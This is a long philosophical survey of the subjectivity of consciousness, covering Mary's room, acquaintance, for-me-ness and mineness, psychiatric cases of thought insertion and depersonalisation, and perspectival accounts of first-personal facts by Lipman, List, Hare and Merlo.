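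Conee proposes that Mary gains acquaintance with the look of red. In the room she could know every truth about it, including when people experience it, but she had never experienced it herself. Experiencing a quality is the most direct way of being aware of it, and Mary first becomes aware of the look of red in this way outside the room.

A variation on Mary's story shows why someone might separate acquaintance from knowledge of facts. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagines Marianna, who leaves her black-and-white surroundings for a house full of abstract paintings and oddly coloured furniture. She sees blue, but nobody tells her which colour it is. If someone gives her four coloured slides and asks which matches the daytime sky, she can only guess. She is acquainted with the look of blue but doesn't know that the sky looks this way to other people. Mary gains the acquaintance and the knowledge together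 when she sees a tomato she knows is red.

Michael Tye has also used acquaintance to defend physicalism. He holds that anyone who is conscious of a shade of red thereby knows the shade, in a perfectly ordinary sense of "know", even if they know no truths about it. Crane (2012), in *Tye on Acquaintance and the Problem of Consciousness*, doubts that the sense is ordinary. Crane knows Athens, but he could not know it without some idea of what it was. He could know it better by learning the way from the Parthenon to Kolonaki, and he still knows it when he is asleep. By contrast, Tye thinks that acquaintance with a shade requires no knowledge of truths, cannot be improved by learning truths about the shade, and may end when the person looks away.

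Crane thinks that seeing can explain everything Tye uses acquaintance to explain. Seeing red enables Mary to know that this is what it is like to see red. Tye accepts that she learns this truth, so he uses acquaintance to explain how she gets her factual knowledge, not to replace it. Conee needs acquaintance to replace factual knowledge, so he would have to show that Mary learns no truth at all. That is difficult because she seems to learn that red looks like this.

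### An old fact in a new way

The most popular physicalist reply accepts that Mary gains factual knowledge but denies that it is knowledge of anything non-physical. Jackson argues that because Mary knew all the scientific facts but did not know what it is like to see red, what it is like to see red is a further fact. Lycan points out that this inference assumes that if fact A is the same as fact B, anyone who knows A knows B. But children know that water is splashing without knowing any chemistry, even though this is the same fact as that a great many H₂O molecules are moving. What people know depends on how they represent it. Once out of the room, Mary uses an introspective concept to represent something she had previously represented only with scientific concepts.

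Some philosophers count facts more finely, so that the splashing of water and the motion of its molecules are two facts. Lycan suggests calling facts counted this way "pieces of information", and he accepts that Mary gains one that no science contains. He denies that this shows that her experience has a non-physical property, just as the splashing does not show that water has a non-chemical property.

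Crane agrees with most of this but dislikes the slogan that Mary learns "an old fact in a new way". Ancient astronomers discovered that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star. This told them something new about the heavens, even though only one planet was involved and they already knew that Hesperus is Hesperus. Lycan would call what they learnt a new piece of information and Crane would call it a new fact, but the two philosophers agree about what exists.

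The comparison with Venus also raises the most serious difficulty for the reply. The astronomers could think of Venus in two ways because it has two properties, being visible in the evening and being visible in the morning. If Mary's case is the same, she must pick out the experience of red by some property she could not use before. The obvious candidate is how the experience feels. A dualist will say that this property is non-physical, so the physicalist still has to show that it is physical.

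Loar answers that Mary's new concept picks out the feel directly. She has a capacity to recognise the experience when it occurs, and the experience triggers that capacity without her having to identify it by some further property. Critics object that a change in temperature also triggers a thermostat's switch, and that triggering does not explain how the look of red is present to Mary's mind when she thinks about it. Loar's account would remove the need for a second property, but, as the critics point out, it leaves that presence unexplained. Crane does not rely on Loar's special concepts, because he thinks Mary can use "this", a word she already had. But he does rely on there being two ways of knowing about one thing, so he too needs to explain how the second way works.

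### A sound argument that leaves physicalism standing

Crane thinks that all three premises are true, and he accepts the conclusion that follows from them, that not all facts are physical facts. He thinks this conclusion is not a problem for physicalists, though he is not one himself.

His reason is that the argument concerns facts in the sense of truths that people can learn. Physicalism is a view about what exists, and it need not imply that people can learn every truth about what exists by studying physics. The "physical facts" in the argument are the facts that Mary can learn in the room. If dualism were true and scientists discovered laws governing non-physical minds, Mary could read about those laws in the room too and still not know what it is like to see red. Lewis had noticed this too, remarking that the starting point was not just that physics lessons couldn't help but that "lessons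 couldn't help".

The argument therefore refutes the view that all factual knowledge is "book-learning". Crane calls a fact subjective if learning it requires having certain kinds of experience or occupying a certain position in the world. John Perry has proposed that Mary's discovery is just self-locating knowledge, like a shopper's discovery that he is the one spilling sugar. Crane once found that comparison more persuasive than he does now. Lipman would say that any such definition misses the point, because it concerns how people learn facts and not the facts themselves.

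Getting from Mary's case to dualism requires a further assumption, and Crane identifies two that would be strong enough. One, which Howard Robinson needs, is that physical science can express the entire nature of any physical thing. If that is true and physical science cannot express what it is like to see red, then what it is like to see red is not physical. But a physicalist can say that science refers to everything there is without providing every way of understanding it.

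Other dualists assume that having an experience reveals its entire nature. Nobody discovers by attending to a pain that it is a brain state, so if the assumption were true, the pain would not be a brain state. The woman with the burn could then refute physicalism just by attending to her pain, and the argument would no longer need Mary. That makes the assumption look very strong, though dualists such as Nida-Rümelin have worked out versions of it in detail. As Crane points out, Mary's story does not support it, because someone who learns a great deal about red by seeing it may not have learnt everything about it.

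### Whether having a feeling is already knowing it

Mary's story concerns knowledge that requires experience, but it leaves open whether the experience is enough. If Mary is too distracted to notice the colour of the first tomato she passes, it is doubtful that she has learnt how red looks.

Chalmers, whom Shabasson quotes, says that there is "something intrinsically epistemic about experience". In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), he holds that whenever people have an experience, they are acquainted with how it feels. But they need not have any concept of the feeling or any belief about it, so someone could be in pain without knowing it. To know how an experience feels, they must at least attend to it and form a concept of it. Most experiences get no such attention, and some fleeting or background ones may be impossible to attend to in the right way.

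Chalmers infers that acquaintance exists from a difference between feelings and other properties, whereas Crane complained that Tye simply asserted it. When Mary attends to the look of red, Chalmers thinks, the look itself becomes part of her concept and fixes what the concept is about. A height cannot become part of a concept in this way. If something two metres tall looks one metre tall, and a person forms a concept of "that height" from its appearance, the concept will be of one metre, because the experience, not the actual height, shaped it. Chalmers proposes that a special relation between people and their own experiences, which he calls acquaintance, makes this difference possible.

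Chalmers uses the same idea to argue that people have limited authority about their own feelings. If the feeling is part of the belief about it, the belief cannot misdescribe the feeling. He claims this only for beliefs formed by attending to a present experience in this way. He allows that people can wrongly believe they are *not* having some experience, and can be mistaken about whether a belief is of this kind. His argument assumes that concepts of feelings cannot be reduced to physical or functional ones, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that.

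Shabasson thinks no account of the relation between experience and knowledge can work. He considers how a feeling and the subject's awareness of it might be related.

Suppose awareness can be mistaken. Shabasson imagines a chamber that manipulates its occupant's brain for ten minutes. On one setting, she is in an agonising state but is aware of it as intensely pleasant, and she remembers it fondly. On the other, she is in a pleasant state that seems agonising. He is willing to bet that anyone would choose the first setting. If so, only the awareness matters, and the state that was supposed to be the feeling makes no difference. Removing that state from the account doesn't solve the problem, since the awareness would then be awareness of nothing.

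Shabasson next considers a feeling without awareness of it. He imagines a patient who needs knee surgery and can choose between two anaesthetics. The old one prevents pain, while the new one allows pain but prevents the patient from being aware of it. He says that the choice could make no difference to her, and that a pain she is wholly unaware of is not a pain. The remaining possibility is that awareness always accompanies a feeling and is never wrong. He argues that this makes feelings impossible to define, because the definition would have to say that the subject knows she has one. It would be like defining a cow as something that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. He concludes that phenomenal consciousness probably does not exist.

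The chamber example is an effective objection to the view that a person could be in agony while it seemed to her, in every respect, that she was enjoying herself. The anaesthetics example is less effective. As Shabasson describes it, the new drug also stops the pain from affecting anything the patient says, does or remembers. She therefore could not tell the two drugs apart, but they might still differ in whether she feels pain. Block thinks an animal can feel pain without monitoring its own mind, so he would ask whether the new drug stops the patient from feeling pain or only from noticing it.

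The argument about definition is the weakest of them. Shabasson assumes that if knowledge of a feeling always accompanies it, then any definition of the feeling must mention that knowledge. But every triangle has three angles, and one can still define a triangle as a closed figure with three straight sides. Similarly, a feeling's nature might guarantee the subject's knowledge of it, even if the definition doesn't mention that knowledge. Shabasson has not ruled this out, although nobody has said what such a nature would be. Chalmers can also avoid the argument by denying that the subject always has the knowledge, since he requires only acquaintance.

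How far the epistemic reading differs from the felt one depends on which of these views is right. If every feeling brought knowledge with it, the two readings would apply to the same experiences. But on Chalmers's view, a newborn baby could be acquainted with its pain while knowing nothing about it. The feeling would come first, and creatures with concepts could then gain knowledge from the inside. If Block is right that pain needs no monitoring, an account of how people know their own pains might not explain why pains hurt. Lycan regards his scanner as explaining the knowledge but not the hurt. Shabasson would give up the feeling and keep the awareness, taking it to be awareness of ordinary physical states of the senses.

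The philosopher Robert Francescotti gives a different reason for keeping the readings apart. He argues that being graspable from only one point of view is neither necessary nor sufficient for an experience to be subjective. One of Crane's examples suggests why it might not be sufficient. Vladimir, lost in a forest, works out his position and says "I am here", pointing at a map. Only someone in his position can learn what he has learnt, but it is a fact about where he is, not about how anything feels. Nagel could answer that he meant a type of point of view that many creatures share, not one man's place in a forest. This would exclude Vladimir's case, but it would not make the condition necessary. Suppose Dennett is right that Mary can work out from her textbooks exactly how red looks. A creature with no colour vision might then be able to do the same, so the look of red would not be graspable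 from only one point of view. People would still experience red when they saw a tomato, and it would feel the same as it does now.

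## Subjective as given to someone

The woman's burn feels hot and sharp, and it feels that way *to her*. Some philosophers think the "for" in Nagel's "something it is like for the organism" is harder to explain than the heat and sharpness. They call experience subjective because it is always present to someone in a way that it is present to nobody else.

Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, traces recent interest in this idea to Joseph Levine and Uriah Kriegel. Levine gives the example of looking at a red diskette case on his computer table. His experience had a reddish character, and it was reddish for him. The case was also red, but there was nothing it was like for the case to be red. The reddishness is the qualitative character of Levine's experience. The experience's subjective character is the fact that there was something it was like for him at all.

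Kriegel relates subjective and qualitative character by treating subjective character as a general feature and each particular feel as an instance of it. Being coloured is general in the same way, since anything coloured must be some particular colour, such as red or blue. Likewise, an experience feels some way to its subject by feeling reddish to her, or bluish, or like the sound of a trumpet. People notice qualitative character by attending to what varies between experiences, and subjective character by attending to what stays the same. Guillot takes these to be two aspects of one thing, and Lipman also holds that neither can occur without the other.

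On Kriegel's view, we should not expect to find subjective character as an extra ingredient in experience, just as a red ball does not have a second quality of being coloured in addition to its redness. Zahavi and Kriegel accept this in *For-Me-Ness*. David Hume looked inward for himself and found only perceptions, such as heat, cold, love and hatred. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that they never claimed there was a sensation of "me" alongside the taste of lemon, only the taste of lemon as it is for someone. But they think this "for" contributes to how the experience feels, and is not just the fact that every experience occurs in somebody.

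To show this, they compare a person who sees a lemon with a blindsight patient who unconsciously registers the same colour and shape. The lemon is present only to the person who sees it. Almost everyone accepts this difference between conscious and unconscious states, but it does not follow that being present to someone is itself something she feels. Robert Howell and Brad Thompson suspect that people who think it is are making a mistake like that of a man who thinks his refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door. People who check whether their experiences feel like their own are reflecting on them, and the reflection may produce the feeling.

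Zahavi (2018), in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, answers that feeling joyful is plainly a different experience from observing somebody else's joy. The two experiences do differ, but the observer sees a face and hears words, while the joyful person feels a mood. Because of these other differences, the comparison cannot show whether an experience's being "for" someone contributes anything by itself.

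### How an experience could be for someone

Many theories of subjective character start from the idea that the woman is aware of her pain. When a person is aware of something, such as the scent of a flower, she has a mental state about it. If the same is true of pain, the woman must have a mental state about her pain.

David Rosenthal thinks a person's awareness of her own conscious state is a separate state. In his *higher-order* theory, a pain is conscious when the person also has a thought that she is in pain. Block classed this kind of awareness as monitoring. The thought is usually unconscious, because it would be conscious only if she had a further thought about it, so the theory does not require an endless series of thoughts.

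Kriegel thinks the pain represents both the damage to the woman's hand and its own occurrence. This *self-representational* theory avoids a difficulty for Rosenthal, who treats the pain and the thought about it as two separate states. On his view, she could have the thought without the pain.

Dan Zahavi rejects the starting assumption. He argues that being aware of something as an object means distinguishing it from oneself. If the woman could know her pain as hers only by observing it as an object, she would already have to know that she was the observer, which would take another observation, and so on. He concludes that experience must contain a simpler awareness of itself, which he calls *pre-reflective* because it comes before reflection. Harry Frankfurt, who held a similar view, compared consciousness to a light that makes itself visible along with whatever it shines on. Kenneth Williford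 also thinks that experience is aware of itself, but he describes this awareness as acquaintance.

Zahavi's argument works against anyone who thinks people identify their experiences as their own by inspecting them, but it works less well against Rosenthal, who can say that a person thinks "I am in pain" without first working out which person she is.

Rosenthal and Kriegel try to explain how an experience can be for someone using only representation, which physicalists already hope to explain in physical terms. If both explanations succeed, this feature of experience will have a physical explanation too. Zahavi offers no such reduction. He and Kriegel call the feature "for-me-ness" and say it is just as mysterious as phenomenal consciousness, but they regard identifying the source of the mystery as progress.

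Even if Rosenthal's theory explained how the woman is aware of her pain, it might not explain why the pain feels hot and sharp. A thought that she is in a certain state would make her aware of that state whether it was a burn or a chill, so the thought alone doesn't explain why a burn and a chill feel different. It is also unclear why the thought should make the state feel like anything, since thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone feel like anything. Francescotti, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore finds it tempting to think that a higher-order theory could explain subjective character even if it didn't explain qualitative character.

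This split verdict is hard to reconcile with Kriegel's comparison with colour. If subjective character is the general feature of feeling some way or other, nobody can explain it without also explaining why experiences feel like anything. That would be like explaining why a ball is coloured but not why it has any colour at all. The verdict makes sense only if "subjective character" means the subject's awareness of her experience. Kriegel also uses the term in that sense, so what a higher-order theory has explained depends on which sense is meant.

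### Awareness of the pain, of oneself, and of the pain as one's own

Guillot thinks the term "subjective character" runs together three kinds of awareness. All three are meant to be part of how an experience feels, and she gives each a name that other writers use loosely:

- **For-me-ness:** the woman is aware of her pain in a way that nobody else is.
- **Me-ness:** in having the pain, she is aware of herself.
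- **Mineness:** she is aware of the pain as her own.

Guillot shows that for-me-ness, me-ness and mineness differ in form. For-me-ness relates a subject *s* to an experience *x*, which she writes as R₁(*s*, *x*). Me-ness relates the subject to herself, R₂(*s*, *s*). Mineness relates her to the fact that the experience is for her, R₃(*s*, [R₁(*s*, *x*)]).

For-me-ness does not entail me-ness. When a person sees a table, the table is present to her, but it does not follow that she is also aware of herself. An experience might be present to her more intimately than a table, but that doesn't guarantee that she is aware of herself either. For the same reason, for-me-ness does not entail mineness. To be aware of a pain as hers, she would have to be aware of more than the pain. Guillot suspects that the vocabulary misleads people. "First-person knowledge" sounds like knowledge *about* the first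 person, but in this debate it means knowledge that only the first person can have.

She is less definite about whether me-ness requires for-me-ness. A pianist may be aware of her fingers, feet and breathing as she plays. Some philosophers hold that people who try to attend to their experiences find only the things they are experiencing. These philosophers could accept that the pianist is aware of the piano and of herself throughout, while denying that she is ever aware of her experience.

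Guillot faults one argument from Zahavi and Kriegel. If someone interrupts a reader to ask what she is experiencing, she can answer at once, and the answer doesn't surprise her. Zahavi and Kriegel think this is because she was aware of her experience all along. Joseph Schear had objected that people can also say at once that the world is more than five minutes old, without having been consciously aware of it all along. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that people have had plenty of time to learn how old the world is, whereas someone who hears a knock at the door can report the new experience the moment it begins. Schear could answer that the experience itself prompts the report, without any earlier awareness of it.

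Guillot finds the argument convincing up to this point. But Zahavi and Kriegel go on to say that for-me-ness is also the basis of the capacity for first-person thought, in creatures that have the capacity. A first-person thought, such as "I am reading", is about the thinker. Awareness of an experience could explain how the reader knows that the experience is occurring, but not how she can think about herself as the one having it. Guillot says me-ness and mineness would be better suited to explain that, but the argument has not established either.

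### Whether the dispute is only about words

Zahavi answers that he uses "mineness" as another word for "for-me-ness", so he never inferred one from the other. He agrees that, as Guillot defines the terms, for-me-ness entails neither of the other two. He also thinks the three occur together less often than she thinks. For example, he doubts that a man who is running for a bus and thinking about it is aware of his experiences as his own.

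Guillot thinks normal experience has all three features, because someone who feels a cat's silky fur can judge without further evidence that she is present and that the experience is hers. But she may need no further evidence because nobody can have an experience without being present. That would justify the judgements even if she had no feeling of herself.

Guillot and Zahavi disagree about what a self is. Guillot treats the self and its experiences as distinct, so awareness of a pain need not be awareness of oneself. Zahavi defends a "minimal self", which he identifies with the way experience is present from the first person. On that view, to be aware of one's experience is already to be aware of oneself, in a thin sense. Guillot accepts that this would follow if the self were minimal in this way, but says the view needs independent support and conflicts with ordinary talk, in which people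 have experiences and outlast them. Zahavi replies that he and others have provided such support.

He cites Galen Strawson's argument that anyone aware of her own awareness is aware of herself, because awareness is a property of a subject and to be aware of a thing's property is to be aware of the thing. Even if this argument is sound, it shows less than Guillot's me-ness seems to require. Someone who notices a patch of green on a branch may be seeing a chameleon without its seeming to her that an animal is there. Similarly, a person might be aware of something that is in fact herself without its seeming to her that she is present.

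In *Basic Intentionality, Primitive Awareness, and Awareness of Oneself*, Nida-Rümelin instead distinguishes three notions. *Basic intentionality* is the fact that in every experience something is present to a subject. *Primitive awareness* is the subject's awareness of having the experience. She says this amounts only to the experience making a difference to how things are for the subject. *Awareness of basic intentionality* is the subject's awareness of being the one to whom something is present.

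Primitive awareness resembles Guillot's for-me-ness, but it adds nothing to having the experience. If Nida-Rümelin is right, the woman in pain needs no additional thought about her pain to be aware of it. Awareness of basic intentionality is closer to me-ness and mineness, except that Nida-Rümelin thinks it is part of every experience, including those of simple animals. She warns against confusing this awareness with basic intentionality itself, which is a fact about how experience is structured, not how it feels. People who confuse the two may conclude that a subject comes into existence by becoming aware of itself. She thinks an experience needs a subject, but self-awareness does not create the subject.

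Her main evidence that this self-awareness is always present is that people recognise it when they reflect on what an experience is like. That leaves her open to the refrigerator-light worry that reflecting on an experience may create the self-awareness people find in it.

### Patients who disown their thoughts and pains

If me-ness and mineness are real features of experience, they might sometimes be absent. Guillot looks for such cases in psychiatry, drawing on work by Alexandre Billon.

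In thought insertion, which occurs in schizophrenia, people find thoughts in their minds that they say are not theirs. One patient said that the thoughts of the broadcaster Eamonn Andrews came into her mind while she was looking at a garden, and that he "treats my mind like a screen". Another said that her own thoughts might have the same content as the inserted ones, but "the feeling isn't the same".

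In depersonalisation, people feel detached from themselves, their bodies and often the world. One said of a pain that "it feels as if it were somebody else's pain". Another compared life to a film and asked, "Who is watching the film?" Most know that these impressions are misleading. Guillot treats Cotard's syndrome as an extreme and delusional form of depersonalisation. Patients with the syndrome may insist that they are dead or do not exist.

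Guillot suggests that inserted thoughts lack mineness but keep for-me-ness and me-ness, while depersonalised experiences keep only for-me-ness. A coherent description of a patient with such experiences is enough to show that the notions differ, even if these diagnoses are wrong. It is harder to establish whether anyone actually has experiences with some of these features but not others.

Her evidence for me-ness is uneven. She infers that patients with inserted thoughts are still aware of themselves partly because they use "I" normally. But the depersonalised patients she quotes also say "I", including the one who asked who was watching the film. She points out that some Cotard patients instead use names such as "Madam Zero". They may have no sense of themselves, or they may be aware that they exist but unable to work out who they are. *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, a critique of the idea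 that drugs can remove all sense of self, raises the second possibility for people who avoid "I" when describing extreme drug experiences. One of them wrote, "I most certainly did not know what 'me' was."

Defenders of universal for-me-ness argue that some form of ownership survives in all these cases. Zahavi and Kriegel point out that inserted thoughts trouble patients because the thoughts occur in their own minds. Miri Albahari distinguishes two kinds of ownership. A person owns a thought *perspectivally* if it appears to her in a way it can appear to nobody else, and *personally* if she identifies herself as its owner. A patient can therefore own a thought perspectivally without owning it personally. Guillot agrees that for-me-ness survives, so this reply does not count against her view.

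The patient DP saw normally but did not immediately recognise that he was the one seeing, and had to infer it. Timothy Lane took this to show that the experience felt like nobody's before the inference. Zahavi and Kriegel again reply that the experience was still available to DP in a way it was available to no one else. That seems right, but it shows only that the experience had for-me-ness. If DP's account is accurate, it is some evidence that a person can see without being aware of the seeing as his own.

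A popular explanation of thought insertion is that patients keep their sense of having the thoughts but lose their sense of producing them. But healthy people also have unbidden thoughts that they have no sense of producing, and they don't attribute them to someone else. Zahavi once suggested that patients also misattribute the thoughts to another person, which would distinguish the two cases, but he now considers that account too simple.

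### How much to read into what patients say

Philosophers often cite two patients, the one who spoke of Eamonn Andrews and one who attributed thoughts such as "Kill God" to a man called Chris. Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi, in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*, object that such examples give a narrow picture of thought insertion. Another patient denied that anyone was inserting thoughts into his head, but further conversation revealed that he had alien thoughts that were simply there. A woman with thoughts about death could not work out whose they were.

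They also warn against taking patients literally. One woman firmly denied hearing voices because she believed that the voices she heard came from real people on the other side of the globe. Similarly, a patient who says "this thought is not mine" may not mean what a philosopher means by it. This weakens the case that mineness is missing, but it also makes it harder to be sure that patients retain a sense of ownership, since both claims depend on interpreting what patients say.

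Henriksen and his co-authors think that for-me-ness is present in schizophrenia but disturbed. One of their patients said, "I look out through my eyes from a retracted point," and could see his skull at the edge of his vision. Another had to read his thoughts like subtitles to know what he was thinking. They compare the disturbance to fruit syrup in water, which colours all of the water without replacing it. They reject the comparison with an artichoke whose outer leaves are damaged while its heart stays sound.

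It is unclear what the syrup could be colouring. If for-me-ness is only the fact that an experience is present to one person in a way that it is to no one else, the patient with the subtitles has it as fully as anyone. Henriksen and colleagues say that his thoughts lack the "warmth and intimacy" that William James found in his own. But Zahavi accepts elsewhere that this warmth may sometimes be completely absent, so it cannot be the feature that he thinks every experience must have. *The future of phenomenological psychopathology* summarises a related argument by Feyaerts, Nelson and Sass that the minimal self cannot be both universal to consciousness and distinctive of what goes wrong in schizophrenia.

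Much of the recent research on depersonalisation concerns the body. In *Dissociative experiences in individuals with subclinical psychosis*, a qualitative study of people with a history of developmental trauma, six participants felt that all or part of their body was lifeless or did not belong to them. Nine described looking at themselves from outside or not feeling inside their bodies. *Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self*, an online study of 514 healthy people, found that those with stronger depersonalisation traits tended to trust their bodily signals less (a correlation of −0.52). They also reported somewhat more dreams in which they watched from outside (0.28).

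Disowning a leg is different from disowning an experience, because someone whose leg feels alien may have no doubt that the strange feeling is hers. People who watch themselves from outside also seem to be aware of themselves as the ones watching, which suggests that their me-ness has moved rather than disappeared. Someone can also be in control without feeling in control. A person quoted in *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* said, "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control."

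Sá Pereira (2026) argues in *For-me-ness* that no single loss could explain depersonalisation, because its symptoms vary so much. Some patients feel unreal while the world seems almost normal to them, and others experience the reverse. He favours the view that several partly independent systems, including those for emotion, memory and the sense of the body, fail in different combinations. He also discusses an account by Adam Bradley, on which a depersonalised person may still feel joy at seeing someone she loves, but feels detached from the joy because it no longer moves her to act or think as it used to.

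Sá Pereira also complains that defenders of for-me-ness treat every case as compatible with their view, so it is unclear what could count against it. He has a point, because any patient who describes an experience from the inside shows by doing so that it was present to her. Zahavi can reply that he uses the cases only to answer alleged counterexamples, but then they are not evidence for his view either. Sá Pereira would replace felt mineness with an unconscious process that registers information relative to the subject's own body, and her ordinary ability to say "I". That might explain why the woman with the burn pulls back her own hand and says that she is hurt. It would not explain why the pain is present to her and not to the nurse, a difference Sá Pereira does not dispute.

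## Subjective as perspectival: facts that hold only from a standpoint

Lipman uses "subjective" for facts that hold from the standpoint of some subjects and not of others. The burn is present to the woman and not to the nurse. Most philosophers would describe this as a difference in how two people are related to one pain, and the woman and the nurse could agree on that description. Lipman thinks it leaves out that the burn hurts from the woman's standpoint and not from the nurse's, which is why he applies the word to facts.

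Lipman introduces this idea through time, because it can sound like a confused way of saying that people experience the world differently. A sunflower in his garden is straight at noon on Monday and bent by Tuesday. On his view, it is a fact on Monday at noon that the flower is straight, full stop, and a separate fact that it is straight at that moment. On Tuesday the second fact still holds, but the first does not. This change does not depend on anyone looking at the flower. Lipman proposes that the world varies from subject to subject in much the way it varies from moment to moment.

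### Lucy and the tomato

Lipman borrows a symbol from the logic of tense, writing "@s(p)" to mean that *p* holds relative to the subject *s*. A standpoint is anything relative to which facts hold, and he assumes that sticks and stones are not standpoints. He also assumes that different things hold relative to different subjects, since otherwise the symbol would be unnecessary.

Some subjective facts might have nothing to do with experience. Liquorice may be tasty from one person's standpoint and not from another's, even when neither is eating or thinking about it. Lipman uses this only as an illustration, because many people would deny that tastiness is a fact. The facts he cares about correspond to conscious states. For every such state, he says, there is some *p* that holds relative to a subject exactly when the subject is in that state.

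Suppose Lucy is looking at a red tomato. On the account Lipman prefers, the relevant *p* is that the tomato appears red, not that it appears red *to Lucy*, because he doesn't build a subject into the appearance. The fact that the tomato appears red is distinct from the fact that this holds from Lucy's standpoint, just as the fact that the flower is straight is distinct from the fact that it is straight on Monday.

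A friend who wants to understand Lucy's experience could think @Lucy(p), that the tomato appears red relative to Lucy. This is true from everyone's standpoint, including that of a neighbour who is colour-blind or asleep, so thinking it brings the friend no closer to Lucy's standpoint than to the neighbour's. He could instead think *p*, that the tomato appears red, which is true only from the standpoints of people who are having that kind of experience. According to Lipman, only the second thought represents what the experience is like.

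The friend may be looking at a white wall, so he can't simply believe that a tomato appears red. Lipman says that the friend represents it *immersively*, as people do when they put themselves in someone else's shoes. Like a belief, an immersive thought aims to describe how things really are and can be true or false, but the thinker doesn't act on it, just as they wouldn't act on a supposition. Someone who dislikes liquorice can represent it immersively as tasty without wanting any. In Lipman's sense, a person adopts a standpoint when everything in the immersive thought holds from that standpoint. People can adopt many standpoints at once, and they can be wrong about whose standpoint they have adopted.

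### The argument in six steps

Lipman uses this apparatus to rebuild Nagel's argument that an objective account of experience must leave something out. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. For any conscious state, there is some *p* such that being in that state is, at least partly, for *p* to hold relative to the subject *and* for *p* to hold.
2. An objective representation is not from the standpoint of only some subjects.
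3. For any specific conscious state that someone is in, there is someone who is not in it.
4. So a representation from the standpoint of only those who are in the state is not objective.
5. A representation that is not from the standpoint of only those who are in the state fails to represent fully what it is like to be in it.
6. So no objective representation of a conscious state fully represents what it is to be in that state.

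Steps 2 and 3 are modest. Step 2 gives a minimal condition on objectivity, and the word "specific" in step 3 excludes general states that all subjects share, such as being conscious. Lipman says that people who want to resist the argument should look at step 1 or at his account of adopting a standpoint, which steps 4 to 6 rely on.

The last few words of step 1 matter most, because the argument needs *p* to hold as well as @Lucy(p). If Lucy's seeing the tomato were only a matter of @Lucy(p), an objective account could state it completely, because @Lucy(p) holds from everyone's standpoint. Lipman's evidence is how experience seems to the person having it. He says that when someone sees a red rose, part of having the experience is that the rose shows itself as reddish, and that if nothing out there did so, the person wouldn't be experiencing it as red. He leaves readers to judge whether their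 own experience is like this.

Lipman's account of adopting a standpoint has a difficulty. A scientist who has never seen colours might read that Lucy's tomato appears red. If she can represent this immersively, she has by definition adopted Lucy's standpoint, though she seems no closer to knowing what seeing red is like. If she can't represent it because she has never seen red, then the understanding depends on what she has experienced, which is the subject of the epistemic reading. Lipman hoped to explain subjectivity without starting from limits on what people can know, and it is unclear from his definition which answer he would give.

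Even if Lipman's argument works, it does not refute physicalism. It moves from a claim about what conscious states are to a limit on objective representations, whereas arguments like the one about Mary move from what somebody can know to a claim about what exists. Whether the limit applies to science depends on whether science has to be objective in his sense, which he leaves to philosophers of science.

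In *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, List (2023) argues that the facts a person states with "I" are not fixed by the third-personal facts, which are the same from every perspective. If physical facts are all third-personal, it follows that they don't fix all the facts. But this reasoning would count equally against a dualist who thinks that a complete list of everyone's physical and non-physical properties would describe the whole world, so it gives no reason to prefer dualism, at least of the usual kind.

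### More than one subject

Two standpoints can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the tomato appears red from Lucy's standpoint but not from her neighbour's. If whatever holds from a standpoint also holds without qualification, then the tomato both does and doesn't appear red.

List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, a paper he finished in 2024, turns this into a general problem. He lists four claims that each look reasonable:

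- For any conscious subject, there are first-personal facts.
- More than one conscious subject is real.
- All the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
- Reality consists of one world.

Suppose Christian List is in total conscious state X and the person he is talking to is in total conscious state Y. He can truly say "I am in X", and she can truly say "I am in Y". Nobody could be in both states at once, so there is no perspective from which both facts hold. If both facts are real, either one world contains facts that cannot hold together or there is more than one world. A theory therefore has to give up at least one of the four claims, though any three of them are consistent.

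A referee objected that the conflict is easy to avoid, because "I am in X" can be true from one perspective and "I am in Y" true from another without contradiction. List replies that statements about what is true from a perspective are third-personal, true whoever considers them, so a person who accepts only facts of this kind has already given up the first claim. That seems correct, but it makes the first claim much stronger than the thought that experience has a first-person character. List concedes that seeing the conflict should make people reconsider how plausible each claim is.

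On List's reading, Caspar Hare gives up the second claim. Hare's view, egocentric presentism, is that the experiences of exactly one subject have a special property of being *present*. Other people are sentient in the sense that they perceive, react and think, but their experiences are absent. Comparing his own pain with another man's, Hare says, "Mine is present and his is absent." He denies that each pain is present to the man who has it. He admits it is strange that creatures were born and died for millions of years with no present experiences among them, and that such experiences then suddenly began with one unremarkable person.

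Merlo's *Subjectivism and the Mental* defends a closely related view. He holds that some propositions are true outright without being true from every point of view, and that one of these is that Giovanni Merlo's mental states are special. He calls his own pains PAINS, in capitals, because he thinks they have the nature of pain in a way that nobody else's do. A critic will say that they only strike him that way because they are his. Merlo answers that his shoes and his nose are also his, yet he isn't tempted to draw the same distinction between them and other people's.

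Merlo counts it as an objective truth that other people have pains, beliefs and hopes, and on Merlo's reading Hare does too. He objects that Hare never connects presence with more familiar properties. Merlo defines ordinary mental states in terms of the special ones. To be in pain, he says, is either to be in PAIN or to be in PAIN from some other point of view. Which point of view is privileged is itself a subjective matter, so from a reader's point of view, the reader is special. Merlo accepts the odd consequence that a reader persuaded by his paper will correctly believe something his account counts as false outright, namely that *her* mental states are the special ones. On his account, her belief is correct because it would be true from her point of view, and he is right to encourage it.

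Merlo also has a practical objection to Hare's applying presence to the things people perceive as well as to their pains. If Hare sees a star explode through a telescope, billions of years after the event, he has to say whether the explosion was present then or is present now. Merlo avoids this problem by applying his special property only to mental states. It is less clear that he avoids solipsism. He models other points of view on other times, and a toothache that ended last year doesn't hurt now. By the same reasoning, the woman's burn is a PAIN only from her own point of view, not outright. Kuijper (2025), in *The Irreducible Subjectivity of Consciousness and its Metaphysical Consequences*, a master's thesis that Lipman supervised, shares some of Merlo's sense of being special. But he also has the opposing intuition that his experience is just one example of what every conscious subject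 has, and he ends up preferring a view that privileges nobody.

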